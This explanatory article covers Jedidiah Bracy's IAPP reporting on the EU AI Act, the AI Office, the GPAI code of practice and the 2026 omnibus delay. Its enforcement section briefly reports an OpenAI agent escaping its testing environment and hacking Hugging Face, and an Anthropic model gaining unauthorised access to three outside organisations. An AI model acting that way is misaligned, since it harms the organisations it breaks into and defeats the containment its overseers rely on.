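# Jedidiah Bracy's coverage of the EU AI Act, the AI Office and the rules for general-purpose AI

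## Who Jedidiah Bracy is and what the EU AI Act requires

Jedidiah Bracy is the editorial director of the IAPP, the International Association of Privacy Professionals, and has covered the European Union's AI Act since it was a proposal. He writes news reports on the law, interviews people who negotiated it or who enforce related laws, and edits what colleagues write about it. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages over several years.

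### Bracy's job and readers

The IAPP, founded in 2000, is a non-profit that trains and certifies privacy professionals. It has more than 70,000 members across 100 countries, according to the description of its podcast, *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*. In late 2024 it expanded its mission beyond privacy to include AI governance, digital responsibility and cybersecurity law, as Bracy noted on the podcast in September 2025. Many of its members now have to work out what the AI Act means for their employers.

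Besides writing, Bracy is the IAPP's editorial director and, according to the association's author page, oversees its news and editorial output, including a daily newsletter and regional digests, and a team that produces white papers, surveys and books. A good deal of AI Act material therefore passes through Bracy's department under other people's names, and it should not be read as Bracy's own opinion.

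Bracy's other main work is the podcast, which began in 2019 and had reached 101 episodes by the spring of 2026. Most episodes are interviews of about 40 minutes with regulators, legislators, lawyers or academics, and few concern the AI Act. Bracy writes for professionals, and several of his articles carry a notice that readers can claim continuing professional education credits for them. These readers want to know which deadline has moved, which products the law covers and what happens next in Brussels, and he mostly answers those questions in his reports.

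### Policy neutrality

On the speakers' page for its Dublin conference, the IAPP (2026) describes itself as policy-neutral and says it has a responsibility to present a broad spectrum of voices. It also publishes opinion columns signed by individual staff members, such as Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, under an editor's note that repeats the statement of neutrality. The same note appeared above Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* on 4 December 2026.

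Bracy's pieces on the AI Act are news rather than opinion. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan (2026) gave a personal account, labeled "opinion", of the June 2026 Dublin conference and referred readers to Bracy's report on the opening keynote.

Bracy's IAPP report of 19 November 2025, *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, is typical of his method. It covers proposals to amend the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Two European commissioners explain and defend the changes. Former commissioner Thierry Breton and the privacy campaigner Max Schrems attack them, and a technology industry association complains that they do not go far enough. Bracy does not take a side. When he writes that the Commission was peeling back rules "it considers onerous", he attributes that judgement to the Commission.

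Bracy's own views are clearer in the Dublin report, *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*. Bracy (2026) wrote that the EU was "no doubt" moving beyond regulating foreign technology companies and towards building its own technology, and that it seemed ready for the task. This is a fairly generous interpretation of where events are heading, but it doesn't recommend a policy. In most of the coverage, strong opinions come from the people Bracy quotes and are evidence only of those people's views.

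### What the Act requires

Legal scholars Kaminski and Selbst (2025) describe the core of the AI Act as a product-safety regime. The EU has long required manufacturers of goods such as machinery and toys to show that a product meets safety requirements before selling it, and the Act extends this approach to software. How much a company has to do depends mainly on what its system is for.

The Act bans some uses of AI, which Folks lists in *EU AI Act*, a chart that the IAPP updated in July 2024. They include social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, systems that exploit people's age or disability, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and certain kinds of predictive policing. The police may not use real-time biometric identification in public places except in narrow, authorised situations. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine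 of up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover or €35 million.

High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or border management, or because it is part of a product covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. The provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and reach adequate levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. The system must then pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards with official recognition, are supposed to set out in practical detail how companies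 can meet them.

Some organisations that merely use a high-risk system must examine its effect on fundamental rights before deploying it. These are public bodies, private operators of public services, and firms that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance.

The transparency duties are lighter and are meant to prevent deception. Users should know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk and get no new obligations of this kind. This group is the largest. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* pointed out when negotiators reached agreement that the Act leaves most uses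 of AI unrestricted.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not fit this scheme because they can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act gives their providers a separate set of duties, which apply whatever customers do with the model. Suppose a company sells a tool for ranking job applicants that it built on another firm's language model. The model's provider has the GPAI duties, while the company selling the tool has the high-risk duties because employment is on the Annex III list.

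The GPAI duties have two levels. The first applies to every provider. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains that providers must document how their models work, keep the documentation current and supply it to the authorities. They also have copyright obligations. The second level applies to GPAI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models itself. Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

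Folks's chart is useful on most of this but unreliable on the GPAI duties. It assigns conformity assessments and fundamental rights assessments to ordinary GPAI models, although both apply to high-risk systems. It also treats following codes of practice as mandatory for the most capable models, but the GPAI code of practice is a voluntary compliance tool, as Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) makes clear.

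### The original timetable

The Act that entered into force in August 2024 set four dates for its main parts:

- 2 February 2025: the bans on unacceptable uses.
- 2 August 2025: the duties for providers of GPAI models.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules, including the transparency duties and the requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III.
- 2 August 2027: the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex I products.

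Providers of GPAI models already on the market received two more years to comply with the GPAI duties, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. From that date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it could demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The transparency duties began to apply on the same day. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone the two high-risk dates, the first by 16 months and the second by a year.

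### Bracy's coverage of the negotiations, 2021 to 2024

Bracy came to the AI Act through privacy law. The IAPP's podcast *From the AI Act to the DSA*, from late 2021, covered the Act and four other proposed digital laws for privacy professionals who were still struggling with the GDPR. A year later Bracy visited the Brussels office of Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian MEP jointly responsible for steering the bill through the European Parliament. According to the IAPP's summary, they discussed the Act's risk categories, the disputes then under way and the overlap with the GDPR.

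Bracy covered the Act most closely in the last weeks of 2023, when Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission were negotiating the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. At an IAPP conference in Boston at the start of November, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, put the chance of finishing before the 2024 European elections at 50-50. More than 100 lines of text were still open. Bracy's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections* (IAPP, 2023) reports that Zenner thought one question was close to settled, as the negotiators had agreed on a "two-tiered approach" to foundation models, the term then used for what the Act calls GPAI models.

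That agreement lasted about two weeks. On 10 November several large member states, including France and Germany, asked for the proposed rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, arguing that they would hurt European start-ups such as the French company Mistral. Parliament's representatives walked out. Bracy interviewed Zenner and Tudorache in Brussels the following week for the IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Zenner said the bill's chances had looked like 10% at best on the day of the walkout but were back to even by the time of the interview. Tudorache called foundation models the hardest of three connected disputes. The other two were about police use of biometric identification and how to divide enforcement between the EU and national authorities. To save time, Tudorache's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei suggested leaving some of the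 detail for a new AI Office to develop later, which is close to what eventually happened with the code of practice for GPAI models.

The next trilogue began on 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators paused to sleep. By then they had provisional terms on GPAI, under which the Commission would keep a list of models that posed a systemic risk and providers would have to publish summaries of their training content. Both terms survived into the Act, so companies now face broadly the two-tier structure that France and Germany had tried to remove. Policing held up the deal for longer. Bracy did not attend the talks, and the IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023) relies on Reuters and Euractiv for most of what happened there. Bracy's main addition to the public record in these weeks was the interviews, in which negotiators described their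 position and their odds while the outcome was still uncertain.

The three institutions reached a political agreement on 8 December. Three days later the podcast released a conversation with Luca Bertuzzi, the Euractiv journalist whose reporting the IAPP described as a window into a fairly opaque process. In May 2024 Bracy interviewed Laura Caroli, who had been Benifei's policy adviser and lead technical negotiator. According to the IAPP's summary, they discussed the obstacles in the talks and criticisms of the finished law, and Caroli explained how the Act differs from the GDPR.

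### Bracy's work since August 2024

Seven later pieces bear on the AI Act or on the plans to change it:

- 19 November 2025: the news report on the Commission's two proposals, the AI omnibus (amendments to the AI Act) and the data omnibus (amendments to the GDPR and other laws).
- 20 November 2025: a podcast interview with Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, recorded in Brussels just before the proposals came out.
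- 17 December 2025: a second interview with Caroli, this time about the AI omnibus, which Bracy introduced in *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus*.
- 9 January 2026: a podcast with the lawyer Omer Tene on the year ahead, with EU digital reform as one subject among several.
- Late April 2026: a news report on a failed round of negotiations, Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026).
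- May 2026: a news report on the agreement that followed on 7 May, Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.
- June 2026: the report from the Dublin conference.

The list is probably incomplete. An archived copy of Bracy's author page ends in May 2024, and Bracy may have written news reports on the Act between August 2024 and November 2025, though none are known. The podcast archive is more reliable. It shows 17 episodes from August 2024 to mid-December 2025, before the second Caroli interview, and none has the AI Act in its title. Bracy's guests in those months discussed security testing of AI systems, AI bills in American states, children's online safety and many other topics.

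During the same period, the first bans took effect, the AI Office published the code of practice, and the GPAI duties began to apply. In his known work, Bracy returns to the Act only when the Commission proposes to change it. The Dublin report covers the AI Office in the most detail. In it, the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, describes what the office does and why she thinks the code still matters.

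## The AI Office and the code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission created the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, by a decision of 24 January 2024. This was about a week before the member states approved the text of the Act and six months before it entered into force. The Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Munch (2024), in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, places it in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology and links it to the aims of encouraging AI development in the EU and protecting the public interest. Its director is Lucilla Sioli, and the commissioner responsible for technology is Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission.

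The office had about 140 staff in 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. When enforcement began that August, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group that campaigns for full enforcement of the Act. The group found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models alone by 2030.

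### What the office can do to a provider

The office has four main powers over companies that provide GPAI models:

- It can request documents and information (Article 91 of the Act).
- It can evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose (Article 92).
- It can require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk (Article 93). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it.
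- It can impose fines (Article 101).

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

Until these powers began on 2 August 2026, the office depended on cooperation. Now a company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can therefore fine a company for not responding without first showing that its model is unsafe.

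The office can also learn about problems from people other than the provider. It has opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers, as 高 (2026) described in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. National authorities, which police most high-risk systems except where the AI omnibus has enlarged the office's role, are further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026.

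### Drafting the code

The Act states the GPAI duties in general terms and mostly does not specify how to meet them. Article 56 provides for a code of practice to fill in the detail. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code covers both the general duties in Article 53 and the extra duties for systemic risk in Article 55.

The AI Office organised the drafting, but independent experts wrote the text. They served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). Andrews wrote in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that there were 13 of these experts and that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed. Work began in September 2024. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the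 third on 11 March 2025, according to the chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Participants could comment on the third draft until 30 March.

The drafting rounds were due to end in April 2025, because the Act required a final code by the start of May. The Commission published the final version about ten weeks late, on 10 July, which left companies three weeks to study it before the GPAI duties began to apply. Companies were also still waiting then for the Commission's guidance on which of them counted as GPAI providers.

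Throughout the process, industry groups mostly called the drafts too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters conceded too much to technology companies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the four working groups, argued that the third draft drastically limited what providers would have to disclose and moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

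A group of MEPs including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Michael McNamara alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency elements from the final version, and that weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk had made it into the text. They also objected that Parliament had no say in these changes, although most providers had "reportedly" received the full text of the final draft. Andrews does not list the deleted passages, so it is hard to tell from the article how much the code was weakened.

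### The three chapters

The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of GPAI models. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A start-up with a modest language model can therefore follow two chapters, while a company whose model carries systemic risk needs all three if it wants to rely on the code for all its duties.

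Under the transparency chapter, a provider records information about its model on a standard documentation form. It has to hand over the parts meant for the AI Office or a national authority only when one of them asks and states its legal basis. Open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they carry systemic risk. Most of the transparency is therefore towards regulators, which helps to explain the MEPs' complaint about what the public would be able to see.

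Under the copyright chapter, a provider commits to having a written policy for following EU copyright law and naming people responsible for that policy. The provider must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers when it collects training data from the web. Its web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) must also skip sites known for publishing copyrighted works without permission, and the EU is to keep a list of these sites.

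The safety and security chapter is the most demanding. A provider must describe its model's systemic risks and set criteria for deciding which are acceptable. It must also estimate when its future models might pass its highest risk tier, and document its security measures and its plans for reducing risk. Because AI changes quickly, signatories accept that the chapter should be read according to its purpose, so a company could not easily defend itself by pointing to a gap in the wording.

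### Who signed and who refused

Signing is voluntary and has no deadline. As an incentive, the European Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing doesn't exempt a company from the Act. A company that doesn't sign has all the same duties and has to show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

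On 1 August 2025 the Commission confirmed the code as an official compliance tool and named the first signatories. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

At first, 26 companies signed the code, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. An undated list of signatories in the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must find another way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

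Meta was the only one of the largest American developers to refuse to sign the code. It said the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

### Who covered the code for the IAPP

Caitlin Andrews, then a staff writer at the IAPP and now listed as a former one, wrote its article on the final code. Andrews collected the reactions from industry groups and MEPs and is the only contributor named. Bracy ran the department that published the article but has no known articles on the drafts.

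Bracy's known account of the code dates from June 2026, almost eleven months after the code was published. It is a small part of the report on the IAPP's Dublin conference and consists mainly of Sioli's remarks to the audience.

### Sioli's case for the Act and the code

Sioli said the AI Act "is not opposed to innovation" and is about "enabling adoption because people need to trust the technology". She gave healthcare as an example of an area where Europe could have an advantage. She wanted hospitals to use AI to improve treatment and make their systems more efficient, not just buy it. Her emphasis on adoption fits the AI Office's job of promoting AI as well as supervising it. She also said the office was monitoring how AI changes professions and skills.

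Much of what Sioli described was help for companies. The office runs a service desk that answers questions about implementing the Act, and it can address recurring problems in later guidance. The AI Pact encourages organisations to comply voluntarily before their legal obligations begin. Bracy also reports that the Commission was working on guidelines and "a Code of Practice" for companies. The GPAI code had been finished for almost a year by then, so Sioli may have meant a separate code on marking AI-generated content, whose first signatories the Commission announced that summer.

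Sioli said she had seen a shift in attitude since the appearance of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and test serious cybersecurity vulnerabilities at scale. She said news of more powerful models reinforced the need to address risks "before these systems enter the European market", and that the code remained important because it helps companies identify and manage those risks. According to Pisonero Hernández, Anthropic had by then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos.

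Bracy reports these claims without a response from a critic of the code, which is normal for a short report on a conference speech. Readers who want the objections can start with Andrews's article from the year before.

### Objections from industry and civil society

Industry groups dispute that the code reduces the burden on companies. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, a technology lobby group, said in July 2025 that the final version was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. He thought companies that signed would carry a heavier burden than those that did not. He accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but thought the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. He also wanted companies to have more time to comply.

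Virkkunen answered that stakeholders had helped to design the code and that it was "aligned with their needs". Benifei said more bluntly that providers had won important concessions and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". Most of the big developers signed it, which suggests that they found it tolerable, though some may have signed mainly to stay on good terms with the regulator.

Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, asked more narrowly for clear Commission guidelines on the scope of the measures and enough time to apply them. Sioli's service desk partly addresses this kind of complaint by giving companies somewhere to take their questions. Her larger claim, that regulation produces trust and trust produces adoption, is harder to assess, and she offered no evidence for it in the remarks Bracy quotes.

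Critics in civil society and Parliament have the opposite worry, that the code and the office require too little of companies. Benifei also partly shares this worry. He defended the final text for its provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but he joined the MEPs who objected to the late removals. He thought the credibility of the EU's rules depended on whether the office followed up with strong oversight and real consequences for companies that did not comply.

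In November 2026, signatories including Pour Demain, two other policy groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, as Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. For instance, a provider knows how much computing power it used to train a model, and that figure helps to determine whether the law treats the model as a systemic risk. Better drafting would not solve this problem, and the signatories called on the EU to build the capacity to check such claims and evaluation results. The European Commission (2026) has promised a new EU capacity for evaluating models, which should start work in 2027 and support the office. That would meet part of the demand, but only after the office has had to deal with its first serious cases.

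### Enforcement since August 2026

Those cases began before the new powers took effect. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

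The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv specifies that the Commission asked over 30 companies about copyright and some developers of the most advanced models about safety. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. On safety, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

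The IAPP covered this step through an outside contributor, Mätzler, who wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* in December 2026 that the office had been very cooperative before August and now expected providers to have prepared. He argued that companies should already have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, and should have signed the code or found another way to comply. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents GPAI providers, so he has seen the process from the companies' side and has a commercial interest in it.

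The Commission's public tone hardened in September. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recall is the strongest measure available, and Regnier said it was for extreme cases.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has since confirmed the requests. It asked both companies about every case in which a model breached containment,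 whether any affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Members of the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole code, including the chapter on safety and security, and the incidents still happened. This weakens Sioli's argument that the code helps companies manage risks but does not refute it, because the public record does not show whether either company broke a commitment in the code or how often the code has prevented something worse.

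The Act's exemption for research may also be an obstacle. Lawyers told reporters that it puts testing out of the office's reach. If they are right, a model that escapes during a test could cause damage outside the laboratory before the relevant duties apply to it. Sioli had spoken in Dublin about dealing with risks before a model enters the European market, the period this exemption affects. The Commission has continued to question both companies, and no fine under the GPAI rules was known by early December 2026.

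## The proposal to delay and simplify the AI Act

The duties for general-purpose AI began to apply on schedule in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, which affect many more companies, were due a year later, but the standards companies needed in order to comply were already late.

Under the AI Act, a company that follows the harmonised standards is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS).

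In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called on the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Within days, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period, but on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay.

In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that resulted from the proposal, legislators explained the delay by saying that both the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. IENE's *EU to Delay 'High Risk' AI Rules Until 2027* (2025) linked the proposal to criticism from large technology companies, and a Commission official told reporters that "simplification is not deregulation". Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) mentions considerable geopolitical pressure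 on the EU as well as the missing standards.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The standards were late, but the first deadline had already passed when the Commission refused a pause in July. The second missed deadline or the pressure may have changed the Commission's mind.

### Bracy's report of 19 November 2025

In the report for the IAPP, Bracy called the two omnibus proposals "a course correction" in the EU's approach to digital regulation, a milder description than critics on either side were giving. Bracy attributed the change to the rapid rise of AI, the growing number of digital laws, pressure from the United States and China, and concerns about competitiveness raised in a report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister.

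Most of the explanation comes from Virkkunen, who spoke at the Commission's press conference. She said the Commission stood by its high standards for privacy, fairness and security, but that "regulation alone is not enough" and the EU had to "get rid of regulatory clutter". She also said the standards for the high-risk rules were behind schedule. Companies would have six months to comply once the Commission confirmed that the standards and other "support tools" were available. The extension would end in December 2027 at the latest.

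Bracy also listed several smaller changes. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps (companies slightly too large to count as SMEs) would have less technical documentation to write. Companies would get more opportunities to test AI under supervision in real-world conditions. The AI Office would gain powers over systems built on GPAI models, so that fewer national authorities would oversee them. Bracy explained that the Commission had put the AI amendments in a separate package so they could pass faster than the data omnibus. Speed mattered because the high-risk rules were originally due to apply less than nine months later.

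Bracy quoted two opposing reactions on the AI side. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act while the EU negotiated it, wrote that Europe should "resist any attempt to unravel these laws" only months after they had entered into force. He thought the pressure came from across the Atlantic and urged Europeans not to be "useful idiots". Breton published his column the day before the proposal came out, so he was attacking the idea of an omnibus, not its final wording.

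The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called the package "a welcome step" but wanted "bolder action". It complained that the package covered little beyond AI, cybersecurity, data and privacy. The association was asking for other digital laws to be simplified too, and its complaint doesn't show whether it thought the AI Act amendments themselves were too weak.

### What Bracy's report left out

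Bracy's report gives only one of the proposal's two timetables. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* gives both. Duties for systems in the sensitive areas of Annex III would begin six months after the Commission's decision, and no later than 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I would begin 12 months after the decision, and no later than 2 August 2028.

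The single cap in Bracy's report therefore leaves out the August 2028 date. A maker of medical devices who relied on it would have planned for a deadline eight months too early. That is safer than planning for one that is too late, but the deadline is the main point of the proposal for that reader. Bracy attributes the cap to Virkkunen, so the simplification may have been hers. A few months later, *Time is of the — high-risk — essence*, by Bracy's colleague Roccia (2026), gave the IAPP's readers both timetables.

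Roccia also covered two disputed changes that Bracy's report doesn't mention. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register a system in a public database if they work in an Annex III area but conclude that the system isn't high-risk. Industry liked the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole. The Commission also wanted to weaken the AI literacy duty, which requires companies to make sure that their staff understand AI.

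She objected mainly to the trigger, calling the timetable "clunky and uncertain" because neither developers nor regulators could know when the Commission would make its decision. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) raised the same problem and pointed out that the omnibus might not pass. The law firm advised its clients to keep preparing.

### The Caroli interview

On 17 December 2025, four weeks after the proposal, Bracy published a recorded interview with Laura Caroli. Caroli had helped to negotiate the rules that the Commission now wanted to change, and had recently moved back to Brussels after a fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Bracy writes in the introduction that the interview covers Caroli's views on the proposed amendments and on how the negotiations would go, but doesn't summarise those views there or say whether Caroli supported the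 delay.

### From proposal to law

Roccia reported that a Council draft of 23 January 2026 and a 5 February draft from Parliament's two lead committees replaced the trigger with fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These were the latest dates the Commission had proposed. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March and the committees adopted theirs on 18 March, according to EPRS (2026).

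On 28 April the negotiators talked for 12 hours without reaching a deal. Casovan (2026) explains in *AI Act Omnibus* that they had already agreed on the dates but disagreed about AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, industrial machinery and toys. Parliament wanted those laws to govern the AI too, which would have taken a large group of high-risk systems out of the AI Act's direct scope. The Council and the Commission opposed this.

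Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who was one of Parliament's two rapporteurs for the AI omnibus, accepted the case for removing overlaps but warned that moving AI into product laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society organisations raised the same concern. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the work on AI standards at CEN and CENELEC, feared that changing the Act's structure would invalidate some of the foundations of that work. If he was right, the omnibus could have set back the standards bodies, although it was meant to give them more time.

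The failure left companies in an awkward position because the original deadline of 2 August 2026 was still law. Casovan reminded readers of this, and Bracy's news report on the talks emphasised that the deadline was approaching.

Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports that the negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. Parliament got most of what it wanted on the disputed products, but only for machinery. Only a small part of the AI Act now applies to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Other products, including medical devices and toys, stay under the Act. The Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit for these products because a product law already gives equal protection. How much duplicate work manufacturers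 avoid will depend on those decisions.

The deal also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

Formal adoption took less than three months. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) shows that the Council adopted it on 29 June; the EPRS briefing wrongly gives 29 May. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, as the IAPP's researcher Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026), six days before the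 old high-risk deadline.

### When a recruitment system must comply

Software for ranking job applicants, for example, is high-risk under Annex III, and the original Act required companies that sell it to comply by 2 August 2026.

Under the proposal, the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest, even if the Commission never confirmed this. For example, if it had done so on 1 March 2027, the duties would have started on 1 September 2027.

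The final law sets the date at 2 December 2027, regardless of progress on the standards. The table adds AI in a medical device for comparison.

| | Recruitment software (Annex III) | AI in a medical device (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after its decision, at latest 2 December 2027 | 12 months after its decision, at latest 2 August 2028 |
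| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Official Journal text from the European Union (2026) applies the high-risk rules to systems already on the market before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a company that first sells its software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

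The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to put recruitment tools on the market and benefit from it. A company that updates its software often may lose the exemption quickly, depending on what regulators treat as a significant change.

Fixed dates remove the uncertainty that Roccia complained about, but they bring back the risk that the rules will start before the standards are ready. By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, and the others were still in development.

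### What else changed

The final law keeps most of the simplifications that Bracy listed in November. SMEs and small mid-caps can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the lower of the two now applies to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can therefore be fined at most €3 million for such a breach, instead of €15 million.

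The AI Office gained more authority than Bracy's short mention suggested. It alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the office supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority still supervises a recruitment tool that another company builds on OpenAI's model. National authorities also keep responsibility for some sensitive areas, such as law enforcement and border management. For the systems it supervises, the office can inspect company premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines, including daily penalties.

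The Commission got only part of what it wanted on the two changes that Roccia discussed. Companies that decide their system isn't high-risk must still register it, but with less information. Companies must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level.

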